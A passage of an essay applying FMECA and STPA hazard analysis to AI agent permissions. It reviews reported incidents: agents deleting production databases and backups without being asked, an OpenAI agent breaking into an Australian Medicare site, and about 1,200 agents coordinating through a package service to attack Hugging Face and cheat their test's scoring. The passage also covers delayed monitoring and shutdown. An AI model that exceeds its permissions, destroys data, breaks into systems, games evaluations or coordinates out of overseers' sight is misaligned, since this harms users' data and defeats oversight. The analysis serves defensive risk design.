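That classification depended on assumptions about the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would quickly recognise the movement, counter it with the controls, and follow the standard procedure if it continued. It had pilots try this in a simulator, but the test moved the tail surface directly without simulating a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor has other effects. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts told the crew that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to deal with all of this at once, and they didn't respond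 as Boeing had assumed. (A different crew had the same fault on the previous flight of one of the aircraft. They switched off the automatic control of the tail and landed safely, so recovery was possible.)

The severity score already counted the pilot as a safeguard. This mattered because aviation sets its reliability targets by severity, and a major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing developed a software update with additional protection after the first crash. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the US aviation regulator because manufacturers were still using the same assessment process for new designs.

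The operations firm could make the same mistake by scoring volume deletion as a 5 because an engineer can restore the backup within an hour. Even if the engineer has done so in a drill, a real deletion could also take down the chat system that delivers the alarm, or the password store that the engineer needs to log in. The firm should either test recovery with every system that depends on the volume switched off, or score the deletion as if nobody will recover the data.

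### Do severity scores predict attacks?

Computer security offers larger samples than hospitals do. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns people's ratings of a software flaw into a severity score, which organisations use to decide how urgently to fix the flaw. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested whether the flaws with higher scores were the ones attackers used.

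They borrowed the case-control method from medicine. A medical researcher might compare how many lung cancer patients smoke with how many similar people without cancer do. Allodi and Massacci took flaws with similar characteristics and compared the scores of those that attackers had used with the scores of the rest. These are the results for their sample from the US national vulnerability database:

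| CVSS score | Attackers used the flaw | No recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 48 | 912 |
| Low | 4 | 285 |

About 92% of the flaws that attackers used had a medium or high score, but so did about 76% of the flaws with no recorded attack. An organisation that fixed every flaw with a medium or high score would have fixed 77% of the sample, including 19 flaws with no recorded attack for every one that attackers used. Fixing 77% of the flaws at random would have caught about 77% of those that attackers used, so the scores were better than chance, but not by much.

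Knowing which flaws criminals' ready-made exploit kits targeted was far more informative. Attackers had used 78 of the 103 flaws (76%) that Allodi and Massacci found in these kits, compared with only 4% of those in the national database sample.

The test is slightly unfair because CVSS measures how bad a flaw is, not how likely an attack is, and because some attacks go unrecorded. But organisations use the scores to set priorities, much as an operator would use an RPN. People assign the underlying ratings by hand and may be inconsistent. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) was, to its researchers' knowledge, the first study to test their consistency systematically for common types of flaw.

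Unlike the hospital studies, the vulnerability study counts unnecessary warnings as well as misses. A firm needs both figures to judge its permission table. A table that required approval for three-quarters of the agent's actions would cover most incidents but swamp the reviewer with requests. The firm could count how many incidents came from actions in the automatic and logged tiers, and how many harmless requests the reviewer had to approve for each one that should be refused.

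### Adding incidents to the table

Most of these researchers recommend combining failure mode analysis with incident reports. Kornek and colleagues built a system that does this continuously. When staff report an incident, they see a button for each failure mode listed for that step and one for a new issue. A safety officer works out which failure mode could have caused each new issue and suggests scores, which a team then reviews.

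Staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis. Of these, 91 matched a failure mode already on the list, and the other 42 led to the 16 new ones. The list grew from 23 failure modes to 39 without anybody having to repeat the whole analysis, which saved staff time. Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis took 29.5 staff hours, and they cite others that took up to 258.

Updating the occurrence scores was much harder. Kornek and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether a failure was happening more often than its score implied. After ten months, the test supported raising one score from 3 to 4. That failure, in which staff left out or mislabelled the outlines of organs that the radiation should avoid, had 68 reports by the end of the study. The other 38 scores stayed the same because there were too few reports. The researchers, two of whom have a patent pending on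 part of the software, acknowledge that local incident reports don't seem a feasible way to verify occurrence scores.

They never lowered a score because of a lack of reports, since staff may have stopped reporting. An agent's operator should adopt the same rule. Gaius, the self-repairing software system, by contrast, lowers a fault's occurrence score after a successful repair. A rise in reports can also mislead. In Kapur's department, reporting rose by 47% after a redesign of the reporting system, but adverse events did not increase.

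An operator of agents has an advantage over a hospital because software can log every tool call. Kornek and colleagues suggest that automatic database queries could replace some voluntary reports, for example by counting how often staff finished a plan on time. The operations firm could likewise count the refunds that staff later reversed, or the deleted volumes that somebody asked to restore. It would still depend on people to report mistakes that leave no such trace, like an outdated wiki answer that someone believed.

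Updating the table helps only after something has gone wrong, so the firm also has to decide what to do about failures nobody has listed. It can require approval for any action that isn't in the table, but a listed action whose worst failure mode is missing may already be in the automatic tier. Limiting the agent's credentials offers some protection in that case, because it restricts the damage even if nobody predicted the failure.

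## Would such an analysis have prevented recent agent incidents?

The hospital researchers could compare incidents with an existing list. Nobody seems to have published a worksheet for an AI agent that later caused an incident, so we can only ask in hindsight what a worksheet written the day before the incident would have contained.

This is easy to rig, because anyone who has read about a deleted database can write "agent deletes the database" and give it a 10. Three questions make the test fairer:

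1. Could a competent team have written the row beforehand, from what it knew or could have looked up?
2. Which tier would the action have got, under the RPN and under the severity-first rule?
3. Would that tier have bound the credential that the agent used?

The row has to name the action and what it would damage, so "the agent does something harmful" doesn't count. The scores also have to be ones a team might have given before the incident. Each incident below therefore gets an occurrence score of 2, because a team would have expected it to be rare, and a detection score of 9, because nobody could have stepped in between the call and the harm. The RPN is therefore 18 times the severity score.

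Under the operations firm's cut-offs, a severity of 9 or 10 then requires approval, while a 7 or 8 requires only logging. The severity-first rule is one tier stricter in every case. The severities are illustrative.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the storage volume that held its production database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has the right date. The news story in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) has "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday.)

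According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

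The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping these companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment service was still billing customers who had signed up in the previous three months, although the restored database had no accounts for them.

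When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were by then working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their data, so the 30 hours is not the length of the outage. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab reports in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

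Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the deletion ran immediately. Crane's account is the only source for the staging task, the token's purpose, the nine seconds and what PocketOS knew about the token. There is even less evidence that the agent meant to delete only a staging volume. That claim comes from an explanation the agent wrote afterwards at Crane's request, and a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted.

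### The row PocketOS would have needed

A competent team could have listed "deletes the production volume" as a failure mode and given it a severity of 10. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. In a public case 11 days earlier, a Railway customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same call (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window in the documentation applied only to volumes that customers deleted through the website's dashboard.

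But PocketOS probably wouldn't have put that row on this agent's worksheet. The agent was working in staging, and as far as the company knew, the token in the file could only change domains. "We had no idea", Crane writes, that it could delete volumes. A team with that belief would have scored the token for the harm that a wrong domain setting could do. Here are three rows the team might have written:

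| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | RPN tier | Severity-first tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the production volume | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 | Approval | Withheld |
| The same, if the team assumes the dashboard's 48-hour window applies | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | Logged | Withheld |
| Points a domain at the wrong server | 6 | 2 | 9 | 108 | Logged | Logged |

A team could easily make the mistake in the middle row by reading about the recovery window without noticing that it didn't cover the agent's route. The severity-first rule protects against this mistake, but neither rule protects against the one in the last row, where the team has scored the wrong action.

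Even the right tier might not have stopped the agent. It sent an ordinary web request from the command line, so a rule requiring approval for a "delete volume" tool would not have applied. If PocketOS had required approval for every request, the approver would have seen a volume's ID number, with no name or sign that it was in production.

The agent also had written rules. The one it quoted afterwards forbade destructive git commands, which change a project's code history, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a volume. Crane adds that Cursor's advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy a production system didn't stop the deletion.

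Withholding the action would have worked only if a credential scan had revealed what the token allowed. The company already knew the token existed, so finding it wouldn't have been enough. Someone would have had to suspect that a token made for domains could be used for other things.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one project and one environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab describes concern where a token works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, even one limited to that project and environment might have been able to delete the production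 volume.

### Railway could have written the row more easily

Railway was in a better position than PocketOS to anticipate the deletion. It knew what its tokens could do, and its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, so somebody there had presumably thought about customers deleting the wrong volume. But the delay didn't apply to deletions made with a token. A worksheet with a row for each way to delete a volume would have shown the gap, and antjanlaban's post gave Railway a reason to look for it. Yet Crane reports that when he told Railway's chief executive about the deletion, the reply was "That 1000% shouldn't be possible".

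After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. This protects every customer, including those who have done no failure mode analysis and those whose agents find a token in a file. An operator can't make this change itself, but before giving an agent access, it can ask the provider whether the delay applies to every method of deletion.

The recovery doesn't mean a severity of 10 was too high. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as a data-centre failure, but the employee who answered antjanlaban called the deletion permanent and didn't mention those copies. A team writing its worksheet that week would have had no reason to count on them.

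### Would Replit have been enough warning?

PocketOS wasn't the first company to lose a database this way. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building and running software, wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) lists it among several similar cases. The deletion went through, so the freeze evidently didn't limit the agent's credential.

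A team could have written this row before July 2025, since people have accidentally deleted production databases for decades. The action would have needed approval under the RPN, and the severity-first rule would have withheld it because its severity was 10. Withholding it would probably have prevented the deletion, because the agent was using live database access it already had for its work.

Suppose PocketOS had then added the Replit incident to its own worksheet. The new row might have read like this:

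- Failure mode: agent deletes the production database
- Cause: agent works directly on the live system
- Control: keep the agent in staging, with rules against destructive commands

On 24 April, PocketOS would have had good reason to think it met this row's requirements, because its agent was working in staging and had rules. Adding the Replit incident to the analysis would have settled the severity rating, but the team would still have looked for the wrong cause. Under the hospital studies' method, the PocketOS deletion would still count as anticipated, because its failure mode was on the list.

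The team could have drawn a broader lesson, that telling an agent not to do something doesn't limit what its credentials allow, and then might have asked which credentials the agent could reach from staging. Madden also mentions an agent that deleted a database along with its snapshots (saved copies), which would have given the team a better reason to check where the backups were. The usefulness of an old incident therefore depends a lot on what the team writes in the "cause" column. "The agent worked on the live system" covers only Replit, but a broader cause like "the agent could reach a credential that could delete production data" also covers PocketOS.

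### The production database in the wrong field

In late July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the production database of a personal website and permission to fix problems on its own. The agent wiped the database within about ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates this to 28 July, although one of its three attached reports says early August.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. It ran "migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. For the comparison, Prisma needed a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds each time. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of instructions (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, "The database is destroyed.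 It's my fault"). Two tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the shadow database the same address as their main database, because this could delete all their data. A team that had read this warning could have listed "uses the production database as the shadow database" as a failure mode in its analysis.

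It is less clear which tier the command would have been given. Nobody's business depended on the site, so its owner might have given the failure a severity of 7. The RPN would then be 126, so the command would run and somebody would read about it later. The severity-first rule would require approval, but the command seems only to compare two things, and the danger is in one long address near the end. An approver who didn't know what a shadow database was would probably have approved it.

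A business with the same setup would score the failure 10 and withhold the action by giving the agent a credential that can't change production. That would have prevented the incident, because the agent used the access it had been given, and a read-only credential can't empty a table. Antipov also recommends read-only access by default and a separate test database.

Madden, who works for Prisma, argues that such cases are failures of the tools rather than of the agents. Prisma's new version has no shadow database and no command that resets everything. Madden has a product to promote, but *MIL-STD-882E* also puts removing the hazard first. He acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

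### A deletion that may not have involved an agent

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027 (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again.

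*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the edit and a backup had failed, with no AI involved. TV4 commissioned the series and isn't neutral, but it gave its account on the record, while Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim that an agent was responsible as disputed from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* included TV4's finding but kept the agent in the headline.

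An analyst could have written the row without knowing who would make the mistake. "Somebody with write access deletes the finished edit, and the backup doesn't work" is an obvious failure mode for a company whose product is a set of files. Its severity is 8 because the company would lose months of work but not the footage. The action would therefore require logging under the RPN and approval under the severity-first rule. Testing the backup would have helped whether or not TV4 is right, but if it is, no agent permission would have made a difference.

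### A break-in that needed no credential

The most awkward case for permission tiers was a break-in, not a deletion. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out instructions sent through the site's public reporting page.

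*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency responsible for Medicare that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the agency on 10 September, after 83 days.

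A company that tests its models' hacking skills could have listed "breaks into a website while researching" as a failure mode. A small firm with a research agent probably wouldn't have, because looking up statistics sounds like one of the safest tasks an agent can do. With a severity of 9, the failure mode has an RPN of 162 and the action needs approval. Under the severity-first rule, the firm withholds permission for the action.

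Withholding credentials would not have stopped the agent, because it needed no private account or password, according to OpenAI's email. The server was accepting instructions from anyone who found the flaw. Requiring approval would have worked only if a person had reviewed every request and recognised which ones contained an attack, since the harmful requests went through the same public page as legitimate ones. A list of permitted websites wouldn't have helped either, because a researcher studying medical spending in Australia would want this site on the list.

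The operator could have cut off the agent's internet access and given it downloaded copies of the data, or let it open web pages but not send anything through them. Both measures restrict what the agent can reach rather than its credentials, and both make it less useful for research. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, raises further problems because many agents took part.

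### How much of this is hindsight?

Some of the warnings have firm dates. Antjanlaban's volume disappeared 11 days before PocketOS's, and the Railway employee was quoting existing documentation. But a warning is much easier to find once somebody knows which one mattered. A company that uses 20 outside services may have thousands of pages of documentation, and most of the warnings in them may never become relevant.

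The same is true of the missing row at PocketOS. If an agent can reach 20 credentials and attempt 50 operations with each, there are 1,000 combinations to consider. "Domain token deletes a volume" is only one of them, and before 24 April it would have seemed one of the less plausible.

A team can avoid guessing the right combination by writing one row for each credential and scoring the worst thing the service would let its holder do. That makes 20 rows instead of 1,000. For PocketOS, somebody would have had to find out what the domain token allowed in order to fill in the row. For the personal website, the row would have read "empties the production database", whatever command the agent used. This method wouldn't have helped with the Medicare portal, because there was no credential to write a row about.

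### What incident databases leave out

All five cases became public because something went wrong, or seemed to. Deletions that an approver refuses are rarely reported. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) is an exception, posted only because the user mistakenly thought that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database. The agent puts destructive changes in a queue for the user to review, and these had never taken effect. An automatic reply pointed out that the user's screenshots showed them as "discarded".

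Leaving out the near misses can make a good safeguard look useless. Suppose that agents make 10,000 deletions with a person's approval and 1,000 without, that one deletion in 200 is a mistake, and that approvers catch 80% of mistakes:

- With approval: 50 mistakes, of which 40 are caught and 10 get through
- Without approval: 5 mistakes, all of which get through

A database that recorded all 15 losses would omit the 40 that approval prevented. Because a person had approved the actions behind two-thirds of the recorded losses, a reader might conclude that approval doesn't work. To judge a safeguard, an operator needs to know how many actions it applied to and how many mistakes it stopped. The operator's logs can supply the first figure, and a record of refused requests helps with the second.

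The failures that become public aren't typical either. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's agent deleted a disk holding about 400 MB of production backups. Nobody replied, and the user marked the thread as solved without explaining how. The PocketOS incident, by contrast, became well known partly because the company's founder wrote a long, angry post about it. Stale wiki answers will rarely get into an incident database, even if they do more harm in total than the deletions.

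Which incidents become known also depends on who is looking for them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes break-ins and sandbox escapes disclosed over a few weeks in July and August, most of them from tests at AI companies. These companies record what their agents do and have staff to search the records, yet one break-in still went unnoticed for months. A small firm may never find out that its agent did something similar.

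The records can also be wrong about how bad an incident was. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes Crane's 30-hour wait as a "30-hour outage" and reports "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. The report in the AI Incident Database also omits the recovery, ending with PocketOS rebuilding its records by hand. An analyst who based severity scores on these entries would be relying on news from the first weekend.

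Large incident counts have the same limits. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Such a list is a good source of failure modes to add to a worksheet, but it can't supply an occurrence score, because 188 failures could come from a million actions or a hundred billion.

### The five cases compared

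The entry for the television edit assumes that Aftonbladet's sources were right about the agent.

| Case | Could a team have written the row? | RPN and tier | Severity-first tier | Would the tier have bound the credential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | 180, approval | Withheld | Probably, if the agent had lost its access to the live database |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes for deleting the volume, probably not for the domain token | 180, approval | Withheld | No, unless somebody had checked what the token allowed |
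| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Yes for an AI developer, probably not for a small firm | 162, approval | Withheld | No, the agent needed no credential |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Yes, the documentation warned of it | 126, logged | Approval | Only if the approver had noticed the production address |
| Television edit, October 2026 | Yes | 144, logged | Approval | Unknown, and irrelevant if a person deleted the edit |

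## What is missed when each action is scored alone?

At PocketOS, one request did the damage, so a single row of a worksheet could at least have described it. Harm can also come from several actions that are each permitted and each work as intended. Suppose the operations agent may read files on the company drive and may send short emails, without attachments, to outside addresses. A team might score the two actions like this:

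| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | RPN tier | Severity-first tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a private file it didn't need | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 | Automatic | Automatic |
| Sends a routine outside email with a mistake in it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | Automatic | Automatic |

But an agent that reads the payroll file and pastes it into an email has sent the staff's bank details to a stranger, which might have a severity of 9, even though neither tool malfunctioned. The team gave reading a low score because the file would stay inside the firm, and gave the email a low score because the message would contain nothing sensitive. Combining the two actions makes both assumptions false. People and models can overlook this even when they see the whole sequence, as the three model judges did when they graded the office assistant's escalating chains no higher than an ordinary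 leak.

### Why not score every pair?

An agent with 200 actions has 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs of actions. An analyst who spent a minute on each pair would need 332 hours, or more than eight working weeks. There are also 1,313,400 groups of three, which would take about 11 working years at the same rate. Neither count includes repeats of the same action, such as 500 small refunds in one night.

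A dependency graph rules out few pairs of actions, because everything an agent reads passes through the model and can turn up in anything it writes. If 120 of the actions read data and the other 80 write or send data, information could flow from one action to the other in 9,600 pairs. Almost all of those pairs are harmless, so the analyst would spend weeks looking for the few that matter.

### Starting from the loss

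System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works backwards from the harm, so it doesn't need the list of pairs. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it in the 2000s. In her view, accidents are failures of control and can happen without any part breaking. The driverless car company Waymo (2020) uses both STPA and FMEA, and says STPA may be better at finding dangerous interactions between components.

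For volume deletion, the four steps go like this:

1. Losses and hazards. The analyst lists the outcomes the firm can't accept, such as losing its customer data, and then the states of the system that could lead to them. One such state, or hazard, is that the agent can delete a volume when no other copy of its data exists.
2. Control structure. The analyst draws who commands what, and what information comes back. Here the engineer instructs the agent and can suspend its credential. The agent sends commands to the storage service, which returns a result to the agent and raises an alarm with the engineer.
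3. Unsafe commands. The analyst goes through every command in the diagram and asks when it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, to mistime it, or to apply it for the wrong length of time.
4. Causal scenarios. The analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could still fail to have its effect.

The third step might produce this table for two of the commands:

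| How the command is unsafe | Agent deletes a volume | Engineer suspends the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Customer data stays on an old disk after the firm promised to erase it | The agent can still reach production after its task has ended |
| Given wrongly | The volume holds the only copy of the live database | The agent loses access halfway through restoring a backup |
| Wrong time or order | The deletion starts before the backup has finished | The engineer acts after the volume has gone |
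| Wrong duration | A bulk clean-up continues past the staging volumes | The engineer lifts the suspension before anyone knows the cause |

For the fourth step, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use four classes of scenario. Applied to volume deletion, they could be:

- The agent has the right information but decides badly. It can see that the volume belongs to production, but treats "clean up old volumes" as covering it.
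- The information is wrong or missing. The storage service lists volumes only by ID number, or somebody's labels are out of date.
- A correct command doesn't get through. The engineer suspends the credential, but a temporary token that the agent obtained earlier still works.
- The command gets through but has an unexpected effect. The agent deletes a volume that somebody meant to keep recoverable for a week, and the service erases it at once.

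The FMECA row for this action contained only "deletes the wrong storage volume" and the scores 10, 2 and 9. Much of the table's middle column would have come from the Department of Defense's 1980 checklist. The right-hand column is new because a person suspends the credential, so a worksheet of the agent's actions has no row for it. The causal scenarios are also more useful than the row's scores for deciding what to build. They suggest showing the approver each volume's name and environment, making deletion wait for the backup, and cancelling temporary tokens along with the main credential.

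STPA can find the payroll leak too. The analyst starts with the loss "private data leaves the firm" and asks when each command could cause it. Sending an email is dangerous when the agent has already read something private. With 200 commands and four ways each can be unsafe, the analyst has 800 questions to ask instead of 19,900 pairs to score. The analyst can still miss the leak by not thinking of the right circumstances.

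### Coding agents inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company that lets agents write code for its own systems. They reconstructed this company from what Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published. They decided against FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise from how components interact. Their reason was methodological, and they didn't run an FMEA to see what it would miss.

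One unsafe command they identified is the safety team shutting an agent down too late, after it has done harm. This can happen without anything breaking. The monitoring software can flag the right session and the team can make the right decision, but the alert may wait in a queue or the decision may need several people's agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described reviewing their agents' sessions after the sessions finish. OpenAI reported a delay of about 30 minutes, while the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

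The finding about eroding safeguards came from a different technique, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which analysts use to look for harm caused by ordinary variation in how people and systems work. Over several months, a company might grant more exceptions to its permission rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agents produce more code. Each change is reasonable on its own, but all three come from the same pressure to work faster. The safeguards therefore weaken together, and a mistake that gets past one is more likely to get past the others.

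FRAM also suggested that reviewers may check an agent's code less independently when they read its explanation alongside the code. Ghanem's rule for approvers is meant to prevent this.

A third technique checks whether companies' published safety plans are complete. It found that the plans described several controls, such as lists of allowed commands, without naming anyone responsible for updating the rules behind them. The plans also named someone who could expand an agent's use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. These omissions matter for any permission table, though the companies may well have people in these roles whom the plans don't mention.

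Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make the analysts' judgements open to inspection. They haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also chose not to rank the hazards, because public documents don't contain the necessary data, so a firm setting permissions would still have to do that.

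### Which method finds more?

At least three studies have used both methods on the same system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analysed a car's collision avoidance system. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students identified safety requirements for software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The third study, by Pawlicki's group in 2016, covered radiosurgery, and its counts appear in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025).

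| Study | Found with FMEA | Found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Sulaman and colleagues | 21 hazards | 22 hazards |
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | 33% of all the requirements found | 44% of all the requirements found |
| Pawlicki's group | 132 failure modes | 83 unsafe commands and 472 causal scenarios |

The collision avoidance study is the most informative because its researchers matched the hazards on the STPA and FMEA lists one by one. The STPA analyst missed eight of the 21 hazards on the FMEA list, including an attacker impersonating a sensor. The FMEA analyst missed 11 of the 22 on the STPA list. (The paper's diagram gives nine, because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.) Going by the paper's percentages, five hazards involved interactions between components, where FMEA is supposed to be weakest. The STPA analyst found all five and the FMEA analyst found three.

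This is only weak evidence about the methods, since one person carried out each analysis. The FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience in industry and the STPA analyst had about five years in research, so the lists might differ because of the analysts rather than the methods. Still, the results suggest that a firm using either method alone would miss many hazards that the other would reveal.

In the student experiment, the remaining 23% of requirements came from a third method. FMEA was quicker than STPA, as is commonly claimed, taking an average of 94 minutes against 116. But the students using STPA found 36% more requirements, so they found slightly more per hour. Only three groups of seven tried each method, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis.

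The radiosurgery counts can't settle the matter, because a failure mode and a causal scenario are different things. One practical difference is that the FMEA produced a shortlist of eight high-risk failures, while the STPA produced no ranking.

Counting hazards doesn't show whether an analysis would have anticipated real accidents. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing an analysis with the hazards people report over a system's lifetime, but notes that such studies are hard to carry out. Hospital researchers have tested FMEA this way, and its lists missed about four in ten incidents. None of these three comparisons included such a test.

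### Groups of agents

Interactions multiply when a firm runs several agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, argue that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe collection. They describe six failure modes for agents within one organisation, with an invented example of each:

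| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading errors | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents buy materials and book trucks to match |
| Miscommunication | One agent calls a damaged substation "stable", and another tells the public that power is back to normal |
| Shared weaknesses | Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same scam |
| Conformity | A panel of planning agents adopts the first one's preference for social media advertising |
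| Poor models of other agents | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices so far that demand collapses |
| Conflicting goals | A stock-control agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid a $10,000 approval limit |

A table of single actions would catch some of these cases. If large orders need approval, a person could question the order for 105,000 units. But the table would miss the split orders, because each purchase is within the agent's permission and the approver never sees it. The examples are hypothetical, so an analyst can use them to learn what to look for, but not how often it happens.

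The Hugging Face break-in is a real case on a much larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them made contact through a service they all used to install software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

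The agents could leave messages for each other using only the minimal permissions for installing software. On a worksheet, "installs a package" would probably have looked like one of the safest actions. Together, the agents also achieved things that none could have managed alone, partly because some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. A score based on what one agent could do would therefore have been too low.

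The case only partly supports the objection. The agents made contact through a permitted action, but nobody had permitted them to attack another company. Ordinary limits on what each agent could reach would still have mattered. The details are less certain than the overall account because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, which were missing a small part of the activity.

### Can FMECA include combinations?

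Nothing in FMECA limits a row to one tool call. Radiotherapy teams routinely score the steps of a whole treatment process, and the FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues had rows for the interfaces between controllers and for the boundary with untrusted devices. The operations firm could add these rows:

- A sequence: the agent reads the payroll file and then emails its contents.
- A data flow: customer records reach an outside address by any route.
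- A shared credential: three agents use the same storage account, so a fault in one can destroy the others' data.
- A shared service: isolated agents can exchange messages through it.

If the payroll sequence has a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 9, its risk priority number is 243 and it needs approval. Scoring the sequence as a whole gives a much better result than scoring its two actions separately.

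FMECA is also familiar. Of the 62 radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, 48 used standard FMEA or something close to it, and only six used STPA. A full STPA can become very long. Carlucci and colleagues analysed seven commands and got about 250 causal scenarios. A language model helped to write these scenarios and then grouped them into a few dozen types. At that rate, an agent with 200 commands would need about 7,000 scenarios.

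The reply is right that FMECA can record a dangerous combination once somebody has thought of it. But an analyst who starts from a list of tools has little reason to think of one, and STPA helps most with this. The firm could therefore use STPA for the few losses it couldn't survive, and add each unsafe command it finds to the FMECA worksheet with the severity of the loss it leads to. The STPA analyst in the collision avoidance study added severity ratings in much the same way, although the method doesn't require them. About 70% of the hazards were rated catastrophic, so the firm may still need another way to choose between the most severe rows.

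### Limits on combinations and totals

The severity-first rule would withhold the payroll sequence, but there is no single credential for the firm to withhold. Taking away either file access or email would stop the leak and also much of the agent's useful work. The firm needs rules that depend on what has already happened:

| Rule | Example | What enforces it |
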